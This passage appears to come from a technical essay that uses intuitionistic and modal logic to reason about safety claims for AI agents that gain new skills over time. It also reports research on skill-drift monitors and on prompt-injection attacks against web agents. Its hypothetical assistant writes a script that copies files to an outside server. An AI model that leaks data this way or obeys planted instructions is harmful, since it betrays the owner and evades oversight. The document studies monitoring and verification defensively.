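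Besides requiring repeated checks, versioning keeps old versions in the domain, because domains can only expand. Suppose the auditor shows that the first version of "match" leaks data, and a programmer fixes the fault in the second. No later stage forces "all actions are safe", because the first version is still one of the actions. The company can limit the claim to some of the actions or, if nobody can restore the faulty version, start a new model whose first stage comes after its deletion. Old versions also increase the number of sequences. If each of four tools has had one update, the domain contains eight versions and 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 sequences of up to three steps, although many of them could never run, since the agent never has both versions of a tool at once.

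### Unchanged actions in changed surroundings

An action can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. Suppose the company accepts the assistant's payment tool because the owner must approve every payment. If the company later removes the approval step, the same tool can empty the account. Its fingerprint stays the same, so identifying actions by their contents does not detect the problem.

The agent's surroundings also include text it has read. Xie and colleagues gave ten models 118 risky requests from fields such as finance, privacy and personnel. On average, the models approved 15.7% of the requests when shown unrelated material, 27.0% when shown an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% when an advisory skill gave a strongly worded assessment without authorising anything. A model of sequences could represent the advisory skill as an added step, but the related description involved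 no second skill, so it would not appear as a new sequence. The related description did not raise approvals for every model; GPT-5.4's fell from 9.5% to 7.1%.

Stored instructions can outlive the situation they were meant for. Suppose the owner, before going on holiday, tells the assistant to pay a regular supplier without asking that week, and the assistant saves this as a standing rule. The rule is harmless that week, but it stays in force after the owner returns. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) find that many kinds of legitimate stored material become unsafe in this way, when the agent reuses them for longer, with more authority or more widely than the original conditions justified. Deleting the rule may not be enough, because the assistant may already have written a skill that contains it. They also find little evidence on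 whether developers can repair such derived material.

Outside services also change. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, notes that a change in a tool, a data format or an API (the interface through which one program uses another) can invalidate a skill that nobody has modified, and that most current systems cannot detect this. To measure the problem, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a test set of 880 pairs, each matching a skill with a possible change. A language model proposed the change in 174 pairs, and another 107 contained changes from real software registries and changelogs. The other 599 were controls, in which the text or its values might differ but the skill still worked.

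Their monitor, SkillGuard, reads a skill and lists the skill's assumptions about its surroundings, such as the address of a service or the version of a package. It then checks only the assumptions the skill depends on, not those it merely mentions. It found 76% of the known changes with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. It raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, whereas a monitor that checked every address and version number had a false-alarm rate of 40%.

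Fan and colleagues also ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills, without telling it what had changed. They had already confirmed that 22 of these were outdated. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, of which 12 were among the 22, and the other two turned out on a second look to be outdated as well. But 10 of the 35 skills it did not flag were also outdated, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that a skill still works. An outdated skill is usually just broken, but it can be dangerous, for example if a bank changes the order of the fields in a payment form.

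The modeller could make the surroundings part of the individual, so that "pay with owner's approval" and "pay without approval" are different actions. This restores heredity and suits a few important conditions, but it works less well for everything a skill depends on. SkillGuard recorded a median of 22 assumptions per skill with its best model. Some of those are incidental, but a change in any of the others would create a new individual. Fan and colleagues found that a language model repaired 10% of cases in one attempt when told only that a skill was outdated, and 78% when told which assumption had failed. Each successful repair would also create a new individual, which someone has to check.

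### Recording what happened and when

Another repair is to replace "safe" with a dated fact, such as "passed test T on 3 March". No later event can change what happened on 3 March, so the predicate obeys heredity. The modeller can use one predicate for each test and date, which keeps only actions in the domain and preserves the usual meaning of "all actions". Dated facts also handle withdrawal, since "could restore the backup on 3 March" remains true after someone deletes the tool and "can restore the backup" becomes false.

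The record should describe the test and leave out the auditor's conclusion. A dated conclusion such as "was safe on 3 March" can still turn out to be wrong. De and Omori's *More on Empirical Negation* gives the example of someone who counts the leaves in a garden and mistakenly arrives at ten thousand. It remains true that the person counted ten thousand, although the garden never had that many leaves. Similarly, "test T returned a pass on 3 March" remains true even if T is later found to be a bad test.

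The drawback is that a stage now forces claims about tests, while the company wants to know about safety. Getting from "passed on 3 March" to "safe today" requires knowing that the test was good and that nothing relevant has changed since. The second condition can stop being true. One can date it too ("the monitor raised no alarm on 10 March"), but SkillGuard's misses show how much doubt would remain. Someone has to judge outside the model whether the action is still safe, and renew that judgement over time. A safety report should state this judgement separately from what the model establishes.

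### Letting facts lapse

The modeller can instead give up heredity and use a modal logic, in which a basic fact may hold at one stage and fail at a later one. Such a logic has an operator □, and □A holds at a stage if A holds there and at every later stage. The three readings of "all actions are safe" then have separate formulas:

- ∀x Safe(x): all present actions are safe now.
- ∀x □Safe(x): all present actions will stay safe.
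- □∀x Safe(x): all actions, present or future, are safe.

Without heredity, a modeller can describe a tool that is safe today but becomes dangerous after the company removes the approval step.

Kripke related the two approaches by mapping intuitionistic logic into the modal logic S4, whose stages have the same kind of ordering. In the standard version of this mapping, a basic fact P becomes □P. If □P holds at a stage, P holds at all later stages, and so does □P. An intuitionistic model in effect records only facts that will last, while the modal model can also record temporary ones. A temporal logic can also express how long a fact lasts, as in "safe until the company removes the approval step".

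Without heredity, conclusions no longer transfer automatically to later stages. With heredity, an auditor who has established that "match" is safe may conclude "if the owner connects the bank, match is safe", because the first fact will still hold after the bank is connected. If facts can lapse, this inference fails, and the auditor has to show that "match" stays safe after the connection. Establishing □Safe(x) takes as much work as establishing a hereditary version of "safe". Modal logic therefore suits agents whose actions regularly become available and unavailable, or whose surroundings change back and forth. When most of the relevant facts are permanent, or can be made permanent by adding a date, it is simpler to keep heredity.

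### Three meanings of "not safe"

An auditor who reports that an action is "not safe" may mean that nobody has shown it to be safe, that someone has shown it to be unsafe, or that nobody will ever be able to show that it is safe. Intuitionistic negation expresses the last of these. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notation, where k ⊩ A means that stage k forces A, the rule is

k ⊩ ¬A if and only if there is no k′ ≥ k with k′ ⊩ A.

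Three actions show how the three meanings differ: a skill that the assistant has just written and the auditor will check and approve tomorrow, a closed tool whose supplier will never let anyone find out what it does, and the payment tool, which someone has seen sending money out of the company.

| Action | Not shown safe | Shown unsafe | Can never be shown safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New skill, awaiting its check | yes | no | no |
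| Closed tool | yes | no | yes |
| Payment tool | yes | yes | yes |

"Not shown safe" means that the stage does not force Safe(x). This describes the stage and cannot be a basic predicate, because tomorrow's check will overturn it for the new skill. "Shown unsafe" can be a basic predicate, since it is a positive finding that someone can establish and keep. The modeller adds a predicate Unsafe(x), subject to heredity, and requires that no stage marks the same action as both safe and unsafe. If a stage marks an action as unsafe, every later stage does too, so none of them can mark it as safe, and the first stage forces ¬Safe(x). A stage can also force ¬Safe(x) without marking the action as unsafe, as the closed tool shows. If nobody can ever show that tool to be unsafe either, the model forces both "not safe" and "not unsafe" without contradiction, so a certificate that an action is "not unsafe"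 does not establish that it is safe.

Logicians have studied this kind of direct refutation since David Nelson introduced it as "constructible falsity" in 1949. *Intuitionistic views on connexive constructible falsity* explains that in Nelson's system N3, a direct refutation implies the intuitionistic negation, just as Unsafe(x) implies ¬Safe(x) above. The related system N4 lacks this constraint, so a model could contain contradictory findings from two auditors. N3 is the better choice for a safety claim because someone must settle the disagreement before either finding enters the model.

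The modeller also has to be careful about where the model ends, because a stage with nothing after it forces every claim or its negation. If a model ends on Tuesday, when the new skill has been written but not checked, Tuesday's stage forces "the skill is not safe" only because the model has no later stage at which the auditor finishes the check. Adding that stage removes the false conclusion. A modeller who relies on a model's negations should include in it the discoveries people could still make as well as the actions the agent could still acquire.

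De and Omori provide a way to express "not shown safe" within the language. They point out that Goldbach's conjecture, an old unsolved problem about prime numbers, is undecided but not necessarily undecidable, and that intuitionistic negation can express only the stronger claim of undecidability. Their logic adds a second negation, ∼, and singles out one stage g as the present. At every stage, ∼A holds exactly when g does not force A. Since g is fixed, ∼A obeys heredity. It means that there was not enough evidence for A at g, which later evidence cannot change.

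At a later stage A and ∼A can therefore both hold. If g is Tuesday, then on Wednesday "the skill is safe" and "on Tuesday nobody had shown that the skill was safe" are both true. Ordinarily, if one can derive B from A, one may assert "if A, then B", but this rule fails in De and Omori's logic. One can derive ∼∼A from A, because a premise has to hold at g, but "if A, then ∼∼A" is not a theorem, because A may become established only after g. The logic also has no quantifiers, so anyone who applies it to a growing set of actions must decide what ∼Safe(x) means for an action that did not exist at g.

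## Working out which universal claims a stage forces

To find out whether a stage forces a claim, one starts from the basic facts at that stage and applies a rule for each connective and quantifier in the claim. The rule for "all" also covers the actions at every later stage, so a stage whose own actions are all safe does not force "all actions are safe" if a later stage adds an unsafe one.

### A model with four stages

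Suppose the bookkeeping assistant starts at stage s₀ with two actions, reading invoices and drafting emails. The owner may connect a mail account, which adds "send" and leads to s₁. The owner may then connect the bank, which adds "pay" and leads to s₂. Alternatively, the assistant may write its own script before the owner connects anything, which leads to s₃. An auditor finds that the script copies files to a server outside the company, and the company gives the assistant no more tools. Connecting the mail account permanently disables script writing, so the script cannot appear after s₁.

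An action counts as safe here if, on its own, it moves no money or data out of the company without the owner's approval. "Send" and "pay" are safe because both wait for that approval. The approval step is part of their code, so removing it would create a different action without violating heredity. The model leaves out sequences of actions to keep the lists short.

| Stage | Comes after | Domain | Shown safe | Shown unsafe |
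|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | – | read, draft | read, draft | none |
| s₁ | s₀ | read, draft, send | read, draft, send | none |
| s₂ | s₀, s₁ | read, draft, send, pay | read, draft, send, pay | none |
| s₃ | s₀ | read, draft, script | read, draft | script |

### The forcing rules

Write s ⊩ A for "stage s forces A", and t ≥ s for "t is later than s", which includes the case where t is s itself. The rules are:

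- **Basic facts:** s ⊩ P(a) if a is in I(s, P), the set of actions that someone has established to be P at s.
- **And:** s ⊩ A ∧ B if s ⊩ A and s ⊩ B.
- **Or:** s ⊩ A ∨ B if s ⊩ A or s ⊩ B.
- **There is:** s ⊩ ∃x A(x) if s ⊩ A(a) for some action a in D(s).
- **If:** s ⊩ A → B if every t ≥ s that forces A also forces B.
- **Not:** s ⊩ ¬A if no t ≥ s forces A.
- **For all:** s ⊩ ∀x A(x) if t ⊩ A(a) for every t ≥ s and every action a in D(t).

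Each "if" in this list means "if and only if". One can also treat "not A" as short for "if A, then a contradiction". No stage forces a contradiction, so the rule for "not" follows from the rule for "if". Kuznetsov (2017) remarks in *Logic II* that only "if" and "for all" then have rules that differ from the classical ones.

These differences come from what counts as a proof. In their lecture notes *Intuitionistic Logic*, Nick Bezhanishvili and Dick de Jongh describe a proof of "there is an x with property A" as the name of a constructed object, together with a proof that it has the property. One can have both today. A proof of "every x has property A" is a method that produces a proof for any object someone constructs, now or later. Similarly, a proof of "if A, then B" is a method for turning any proof of A, including any not yet found, into a proof of B.

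In the four-stage model, s₀ forces "if some action can pay, then some action can send", because "pay" appears only at s₂, where the assistant also has "send". It does not force "if some action can send, then some action can pay", because s₁ has "send" without "pay". Under a rule that checked only the current stage, both claims would hold at s₀, where neither tool exists, but the second would fail at s₁.

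Claims with "not" and "for all" carry the same risk. A proof of A would refute "not A", and a new action can be a counterexample to a claim about all actions. But once someone has found an action that can send email, the claim that such an action exists stays true at every later stage, provided that "can send email" obeys heredity and the domain never shrinks.

### Applying the rule for "all"

To apply the rule to "all actions are safe", or ∀x Safe(x), we must check the domain of each later stage for actions that nobody has shown to be safe.

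| Stage | Stages to check | Actions there not shown safe | Forces "all actions are safe"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ | script, at s₃ | no |
| s₁ | s₁, s₂ | none | yes |
| s₂ | s₂ | none | yes |
| s₃ | s₃ | script | no |

Both actions at s₀ are safe and will stay safe. The stage fails to force the claim only because the assistant might still write the script.

The claim becomes forced at s₁ when the assistant can no longer write scripts, even though it has gained an action and nobody has learned anything new about reading or drafting. The result depends on script writing being off as much as on the checks of "send" and "pay". If an employee could turn script writing back on, the model would need a stage after s₁ that contains the script, and s₁ would no longer force the claim.

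### Neither established nor refuted

The rules for "not" and "there is" give the following results for related claims.

| Claim | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions are safe: ∀x Safe(x) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Not all actions are safe: ¬∀x Safe(x) | no | no | no | yes |
| Double negation: ¬¬∀x Safe(x) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Some action is unsafe: ∃x Unsafe(x) | no | no | no | yes |
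| No action is unsafe: ¬∃x Unsafe(x) | no | yes | yes | no |

At s₀, the universal claim is not forced, because the later stage s₃ does not force it. Its negation is not forced either, because the later stage s₁ forces the claim. The double negation also fails at s₀, because s₃ forces the negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a model of the same shape, in which one stage leads to two others and a statement is established at only one of them. It uses the model to show that intuitionistic logic does not prove "not A or not not A", which is weaker than the law of excluded middle.

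A safety report written at s₀ should not describe the universal claim as true, false or probably true based on this model, because the assistant's future is still open. Instead, it can list the possible outcomes. If the owner connects the mail account, all the assistant's actions will be safe from then on, but if the assistant writes the script first, not all of them will be.

Only s₃ forces "some action is unsafe". Stage s₀ does not, because the rule for "there is" requires an example from the present domain, and s₀ has none. This does not rule out an unsafe action later. The script might still be added, so s₀ does not force "no action is unsafe" either.

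Forcing ¬¬A is weaker than forcing A. Kuznetsov explains that a stage forces ¬¬A when from every later stage one can still reach a stage that forces A. Suppose instead that the script is harmless but unchecked at s₃, and add a later stage s₄ at which the auditor has shown it to be safe. Then s₀ forces the double negation of "all actions are safe", because a stage that forces the claim can still be reached from every later stage. But s₀ does not force the claim itself, because at s₃ the assistant has a script that nobody has checked. The double negation holds even if the auditor never does the check, as long as the check remains possible, so it isn't enough for a company deciding whether its agent may run unchecked code.

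Some results in the table are more robust to mistakes in the model than others. The result that s₁ and s₂ force "all actions are safe" depends on the model including every possible later stage. If the modeller has forgotten a stage after s₂ at which the assistant acquires a harmful plug-in, adding it would mean that s₁ and s₂ no longer force the claim. But no stage added after s₃ could change the result that not all actions are safe, because one confirmed example is enough to refute the claim, and the script would still be in the domain and recorded as unsafe.

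### The persistence theorem

Heredity is a requirement on basic facts. The persistence theorem extends it to every claim that the language can express:

*If s ⊩ A and t ≥ s, then t ⊩ A.*

A may contain names of actions in the domain of s. Those actions are also in the domain of t, so A still makes sense there. The theorem is described in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls forcing "monotone", and Block, in *Kripke models for first-order intuitionistic logic*, calls the property "upward persistency".

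The proof is by induction on how A is built. It starts with basic facts and then shows, for each connective and quantifier, that a compound claim persists if its parts do.

- **Basic facts.** If s forces P(a), then a is in I(s, P). By heredity, a is also in I(t, P), so t forces P(a).
- **And.** If s forces A ∧ B, it forces both parts. Both persist to t, so t forces A ∧ B.
- **Or.** If s forces A ∨ B, it forces one of the parts. That part persists to t, so t forces A ∨ B.
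- **There is.** If s forces ∃x A(x), it forces A(a) for some a in D(s). Because domains only expand, a is in D(t), and A(a) persists to t. So t forces ∃x A(x).
- **If.** Suppose s forces A → B, and let u be any stage later than t that forces A. Later stages of later stages are later stages, so u is later than s and must force B. Hence t forces A → B.
- **Not.** If no stage later than s forces A, then no stage later than t does, because all of those are later than s as well.
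- **For all.** Suppose s forces ∀x A(x). Every stage later than t is also later than s, so A holds there of every action in its domain. Hence t forces ∀x A(x). ∎

The cases for "if", "not" and "for all" use only the ordering of the stages. If the rule for "for all" covered only the present domain, its case would fail, because "all actions are safe" would hold at s₀ but not at s₃. Kuznetsov notes that the definition of forcing is designed so that a claim forced at one stage stays forced at every later stage.

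Persistence reduces the number of checks. Applying the rule for "all" directly at s₀ means checking 2 actions at s₀, 3 at s₁, 4 at s₂ and 3 at s₃, or 12 in total. But an action shown to be safe at one stage needs no second check at a later one, so it is enough to check the two original actions and the one that each later stage adds, which makes five checks. If two branches add the same action, each branch needs its own check, because the action may have been shown to be safe on one branch and not on the other.

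In a finite model, one can also work backwards from the last stages. A stage forces "all actions are safe" exactly when its present actions are safe and each stage directly after it forces the claim. A program can check this for any finite model with finite domains. However, no program can decide for every formula whether it holds at every stage of every model. Rybakov (2025) proved in *Superintuitionistic predicate logics of linear frames* that this is true even if the stages form a single line and the formulas use only two variables.

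Persistence also lets "there is" refer to the past. Bezhanishvili and Carai show that "there is" can mean "for some object in the domain of some past stage", where the past includes the present, while "for all" still covers the future. An example from a past stage is still in the domain and still has the property, so this reading gives the same result as looking only at the present. An auditor can therefore support "some action is unsafe" with an old finding, but cannot support "all actions are safe" with an old list.

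### True of the current list, or forced

The statement "every action on the current list is safe" is a local claim. At a stage s it means that every action in D(s) is in I(s, Safe). It is true at s₀, s₁ and s₂ and false at s₃, so it does not persist from s₀.

No formula of the intuitionistic language expresses the local claim. By the persistence theorem, s₃ forces every formula that s₀ forces, so a formula that held at exactly the stages where the local claim is true would also hold at s₃, where the claim is false. A person can still make the claim by describing the stage from outside, for example by writing in an audit report that all the tools installed on a certain date passed.

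The auditor can turn such a report into a lasting claim by naming the actions. "Reading is safe and drafting is safe" is an "and" claim that s₀ forces, and it still holds at s₃. It carries the same information about s₀ as the local claim, and it clearly doesn't cover the script. If there are hundreds of tools, the auditor could attach a list and refer to it by date.

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it contains the sentence "all actions are safe", a reviewer needs to know whether the stage forced that sentence or whether it was only true of the actions the agent had when someone checked. If it was only true of those actions, the next action the agent acquires can make it false, even if nobody made a mistake. If the stage forced it, no later stage in the model can make it false. If it still turns out to be false, the model must contain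 an error, because the modeller left out a stage the agent has reached, a predicate was not hereditary, or someone recorded a basic fact wrongly. The reviewer should therefore ask for reasons to believe that the model's later stages cover everything the agent could become. A guarded claim, which is limited to actions with a stated property, persists in the same way if a stage forces it.

If an agent can never gain an action, its domain is constant, and Kuznetsov shows that "for all" then needs checking only against the present domain. If A holds of every present action, persistence carries this to each later stage, where there are no other actions to check. An audit of a fixed tool set can thus establish a permanent universal claim, as long as the predicate is persistent. The same reasoning fails for an agent that writes skills, because later stages can contain actions that the audit did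 not check.

Kripke's "for all" also differs from a claim about everything that appears in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* contrasts quantifying over the objects that exist now with quantifying over all past, present and future objects. "Every human is born after 1888" is true if it covers only people alive today, but false if it covers everyone in history. For the assistant at s₁, a claim about every action in the model would include the script, which the assistant can no longer write. Kripke's rule covers only the stages that the assistant can still reach, so s₁ forces "all actions are safe". This suits a safety claim, which should not fail because of an action the assistant could once have taken but no longer can.

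### Translating "for all" as "always, for all"

The reference to later stages is hidden inside the intuitionistic "for all". Kurt Gödel's translation into the modal logic S4 makes it explicit with the operator □, read as "always". Linnebo (2026), in *Strict potentialism in modal mirrors*, gives the following rules, where Aᵍ stands for the translation of A:

| Intuitionistic formula | Translation |
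|---|---|
| P(x) | □P(x) |
| A ∧ B | Aᵍ ∧ Bᵍ |
| A ∨ B | Aᵍ ∨ Bᵍ |
| A → B | □(Aᵍ → Bᵍ) |
| ¬A | □¬Aᵍ |
| ∃x A | ∃x Aᵍ |
| ∀x A | □∀x Aᵍ |

The connectives and quantifiers that gain a □ are the ones whose forcing rules involve later stages. On the right-hand side, all connectives and quantifiers have their classical meanings, and ∀ ranges only over the current stage's domain. "All actions are safe" becomes □∀x □Safe(x), or "always, for all x, x is always safe". With expanding domains, the inner □ is redundant because an action that appears at some stage is also present at all later stages, where the outer □ already requires it to be safe.

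Gödel published the translation in 1933 for the connectives alone, and showed that the translation of every theorem of intuitionistic logic is a theorem of S4. J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski published the converse in 1948, although Gödel had found a proof in 1941 and left it in his notes. Helena Rasiowa and Roman Sikorski extended the result to the quantifiers, as did Shôji Maehara independently in 1954. A conclusion therefore follows from premises in intuitionistic logic exactly when its translation follows in S4 from the translations of the premises.

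In *A translation of Maehara's "Eine Darstellung der Intuitionistischen Logik in der Klassischen"* (2026), Justus Becker's English version of the 1954 paper, Maehara places the operator "it is provable that" before every part of a formula. He proves that a derivation of a translated formula may use the law of excluded middle, because one can always remove those uses. An engineer used to classical logic can therefore translate a safety claim, argue about it classically and still reach an intuitionistic result.

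The translation also separates two meanings of "not". The classical statement ¬□∀x Safe(x) means that it is not guaranteed that all actions will always be safe. It is true at s₀ but false at s₁, where the script is no longer possible. The intuitionistic negation, □¬□∀x Safe(x), adds a □ in front and is false at s₀ because the classical statement is false at s₁. Linnebo calls translated formulas positively stable, because they stay true once true, but not necessarily negatively stable, because they can be false now and true later. So a finding that a stage does not force a safety claim may need revising as the agent develops, but a finding that it does will not.

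The translation of "there is" contains no □ or other modal operator, so an example must already exist at the stage. Linnebo regards this as a defect in Kripke's rules when they are applied to mathematical objects that one generates step by step. A stage whose domain contains any numbers can force "every number has a successor" only if that domain already contains infinitely many, although the point of the step-by-step view is that one never has them all. Linnebo proposes a variant in which "there is" means that one can generate an example from what is available now, and shows that intuitionistic logic fits this variant too.

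For agents, the choice of rule affects claims such as "for every action, there is an action that undoes it". Under Kripke's rule, a stage forces this claim only if, at that stage and every later one, the agent has a way to undo each of its actions. Under Linnebo's variant, it would be enough that the agent could write any missing undo actions later. Kripke's rule is better for a safety claim, since someone may need to reverse a mistaken payment before the agent has written the tool for it.

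### The Barcan formula and its converse

The modal formulas ∀x □Safe(x) ("each present action will always be safe") and □∀x Safe(x) ("all actions will always be safe") sound alike. At s₀ the first is true, but the script makes the second false.

Two formulas that Ruth Barcan studied in the 1940s connect claims of these kinds. For any predicate A, they are:

- **Barcan formula:** ∀x □A(x) → □∀x A(x)
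- **Converse Barcan formula:** □∀x A(x) → ∀x □A(x)

The Barcan formula would let an auditor infer from the permanent safety of each present action that all actions are permanently safe, and s₀ is a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula in an equivalent form: for any property, if something with that property will exist one day, then something that already exists will one day have it. Applied to the property "unsafe", the formula implies that the agent can have an unsafe action tomorrow only if one of today's actions will become unsafe. That is false of an agent whose present actions are all permanently safe but that may write a harmful script tomorrow.

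A developer can make this inference without noticing, by proving that each of an agent's 40 tools is permanently safe and then advertising the agent as permanently safe. If the agent can acquire a forty-first tool, the conclusion does not follow, even if all 40 proofs are correct. Under heredity, a present action is safe now exactly when it is always safe, so the developer's mistake is to treat a true local claim as a forced universal one.

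The converse Barcan formula is valid in a model with expanding domains. If all actions in the domain are safe at every stage from now on, then each present action will be safe at all those stages, because it will still be in the domain. This inference can fail in a model whose domains lose deleted tools. Suppose the company monitors each tool only while it is installed. Then "at every stage, all installed tools are monitored" is true, but "each tool installed now will always be monitored" is false if the company removes one next week. The difference could be important if another program still has a copy of that tool.

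Bezhanishvili and Carai state that the converse Barcan formula is valid exactly when domains never lose members, and the Barcan formula is valid exactly when they never gain any. Both are valid only if domains are constant along every path. A company can use this by launching its agent with every tool it will ever have and then only removing tools. In a model whose domains shrink accordingly, if the first day's actions are permanently safe, then all actions will always be safe.

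Bezhanishvili and Carai point out that adding quantifiers in the standard way to a logic with both past and future operators makes the Barcan formula provable, which prevents domains from growing. The cause is the usual axiom that whatever holds of all x holds of any particular y. They weaken it to cover only a y in the current domain. A statement such as "this action has always been logged" then causes no trouble, even though the action did not exist at earlier stages.

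### Which claims persist

In the table below, a claim persists if, once it holds at a stage, it holds at every later stage. The entries depend on "safe" and "unsafe" obeying heredity.

| Type of claim | Example | Does it persist? | What someone must inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local claim | Every action on the current list is safe | No: true at s₀, false at s₃ | Each action in the current domain |
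| Claim about named actions | Reading and drafting are safe | Yes | The named actions |
| Claim about the future of present actions | Each present action will always be safe: ∀x □Safe(x) | No: at s₃ "present" includes the script | Each action in the current domain; without heredity, also at every later stage |
| Universal claim | All actions are safe: ∀x Safe(x), or □∀x Safe(x) in modal logic | Yes | Every action at every later stage, and the reasons for thinking that no stage is missing |
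| Existence claim | Some action is unsafe | Yes | One present action that is an example |
| Conditional claim | If some action can pay, then some action can send | Yes | Every later stage that forces the condition |
| Negated claim | Not all actions are safe | Yes | Every later stage, to confirm that none forces the universal claim; one confirmed unsafe action is enough |
| Double negation | ¬¬∀x Safe(x) | Yes | Every later stage, to confirm that it can still lead to one that forces the universal claim |
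| Report that a claim is not forced | The current stage does not force "all actions are safe" | No: true at s₀, false at s₁ | One later stage with an action not shown to be safe |

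## Universal claims that are forced only under a condition

At s₀ in the four-stage model, the company cannot assert that all the assistant's actions are safe, because the assistant may still write the script. But s₀ forces some weaker, useful claims. The company can limit the claim to certain actions or stages, or allow for unsafe actions as long as an alarm goes off when one arrives.

### Limiting the claim to vetted actions

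A guarded claim covers only the actions with a stated property, called the guard. "Every vetted action is safe" is

∀x (Vetted(x) → Safe(x)).

Let "vetted" mean that an auditor has examined and approved the action, and suppose auditors approve every action except the script as soon as it arrives, and never approve the script. Then s₀ forces the guarded claim. Reading, drafting, sending and paying are safe wherever the assistant has them. The script is unsafe, but it is not vetted at any stage, so the conditional holds for it too.

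We can add a stage s₄ after s₃ with the same three actions. At s₄, a second auditor who hasn't read the first one's findings approves the script. The script is then vetted but unsafe, so the guarded claim fails at s₄. It also fails at s₃ and s₀, because both lead to s₄ and the rule for "if" covers later stages. It stays forced at s₁ and s₂, because the assistant cannot reach s₄ from either.

The new stage only adds a mistaken approval of an old action, so freezing the tool set after s₃ would not have helped. Marquès (2026), in *The Constant Domain Axiom in Toposes*, notes that "if" depends on later stages even when domains are constant.

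The guard must satisfy heredity. Many libraries revise a skill's status, and Li describes systems in which a skill can be tentative, quarantined, promoted, demoted or rolled back. The guard therefore needs a date, as in "was promoted on 3 March". The guarded claim still covers skills that the company has since demoted, so it would still fail if the company demoted the script after s₄.

Guards also differ in whether more actions can come to satisfy them. *A Variant of Thomason's First-Order Logic CF Based on Situations* (Wang and Mott, 1998) studies a logic in which "for all" covers only the present domain. There, a guarded claim is sure to persist if the guard picks out the same individuals at every later stage, but it may fail later if the guard can pick out more. "Everyone here is hungry" may be true of one poor household and false of a larger situation that includes comfortable ones. Under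 Kripke's rules, any guarded claim persists once a stage forces it, but the type of guard still affects how much work it takes to establish the claim. An auditor can establish "every action on the 3 March list is safe" by checking each action on the list. "Every vetted action is safe" also covers skills that nobody has written yet, so someone has to show that vetting will never approve an unsafe one.

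Human reviewers may not always meet that requirement, so an accurate model of human review probably includes a stage like s₄, in which case s₀ does not force the claim. The company can leave such stages out and report an estimated error rate alongside the claim, or it can choose a guard that software enforces. For example, if the guard is "runs in a sandbox that can write only to the invoice folder", an action that satisfies it can send data out on its own only if the sandbox has a fault.

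### Limiting the claim to locked stages

A stage condition is a statement about the whole stage. Let "the library is locked" mean that the assistant can never again save a skill of its own. In the model this holds at s₁ and s₂ only, because connecting the mail account permanently disables script writing. Then s₀ forces

Locked → ∀x Safe(x),

or "if the library is locked, all actions are safe". The only stages with a locked library are s₁ and s₂, and both force "all actions are safe". Adding s₄ makes no difference, since the library is not locked there.

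| Claim | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vetted action is safe (model without s₄) | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Every vetted action is safe (model with s₄) | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| If the library is locked, all actions are safe (model with s₄) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The lock has to be permanent, because if an administrator could open it, "locked" could become false at a later state, which would violate heredity. The domain can also grow while the library is locked, because the owner can still connect tools, such as "pay" at s₂. The claim therefore still depends on the payment tool being safe.

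The condition can stand outside or inside the "for all" without changing where the claim holds, even with expanding domains. For example, "if the library is locked, all actions are safe" holds at exactly the same stages as "for each action, if the library is locked, that action is safe".

The order of events matters because a lock preserves whatever is already in the library, including anything harmful. If the company could lock the library after the assistant had written the script, the model would need a stage after s₃ with both the lock and the script, and s₀ would no longer force the claim.

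An experiment in *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. The team tested web agents on WASP, a set of tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to find. Attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against an agent with no skills. Against an agent that used ASI, a method that learns skills from successful runs, they succeeded 67.5% of the time, and 77.5% when that agent could not save new skills after training. With SkillHarness, the team's own method, the rate was 2.5% whether or not the agent could keep updating its skill library. The library's contents affected the attack success rate far more than whether the agent could update it.

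### Allowing unsafe actions that set off an alarm

A company may accept that an agent could acquire an unsafe action, as long as an alarm goes off when that happens. A new model for this case has two stages.

| Stage | Domain | Shown safe | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ | read | read | off |
| r₁, after r₀ | read, script | read | on |

"The alarm is on" means that it has gone off and nobody can cancel it, so this fact obeys heredity. Compare two claims:

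1. Each action is safe or the alarm is on: ∀x (Safe(x) ∨ Alarm).
2. All actions are safe, or the alarm is on: ∀x Safe(x) ∨ Alarm.

Stage r₀ forces claim 1 because reading is safe at both stages and the alarm is on at r₁, the only stage that has the script. But r₀ does not force claim 2, because it forces neither part. The script at r₁ prevents r₀ from forcing "all actions are safe", and the alarm is still off at r₀.

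Claim 1 is the useful one here, although the two sentences sound almost interchangeable in English. It guarantees that the assistant will never have an unsafe action while the alarm is off. Claim 2 holds only if the alarm is already on or the company already knows that no unsafe action will ever arrive.

An employee who relies on claim 1 and sees that the alarm is off can conclude that all the present actions are safe. This is only a local claim, because the next skill may turn the alarm on. To conclude that all present and future actions are safe, the employee would need the intuitionistic "not", which means that the alarm is not on and never will be, but stage r₀ does not force that.

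The alarm also has to be on as soon as the unsafe action arrives. If the monitor takes an hour to notice the script, the model needs a stage between r₀ and r₁ that has the script and no alarm, and r₀ no longer forces claim 1. In Beth's semantics, as Wang and Mott explain, an "or" claim holds if one part or the other will become true however knowledge grows, so a slow alarm would be enough if it were certain to go off eventually. Kripke's rule is better for an agent that could do damage within the hour.

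Human approval can play the same role as the alarm. In the scheme of *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a person must approve every irreversible call by an unverified skill. A verified skill needs approval only for calls that go beyond the verified part of its manifest, the file that declares what the skill can do. The scheme supports the claim that each irreversible call is either within a verified manifest or approved by a person. It does not follow that either all such calls, present and future, are within verified manifests or a person has already approved one. On the first day there may be only verified skills and no calls to approve, and an unverified skill may arrive on the second.

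### The constant-domain principle

The step from claim 1 to claim 2 is an instance of the constant-domain principle:

∀x (B(x) ∨ A) → (∀x B(x) ∨ A), where A does not depend on x.

The principle fails in the alarm model, but it is valid when every stage has the same domain D. To see why it is valid in that case, take any stage s that forces ∀x (B(x) ∨ A).

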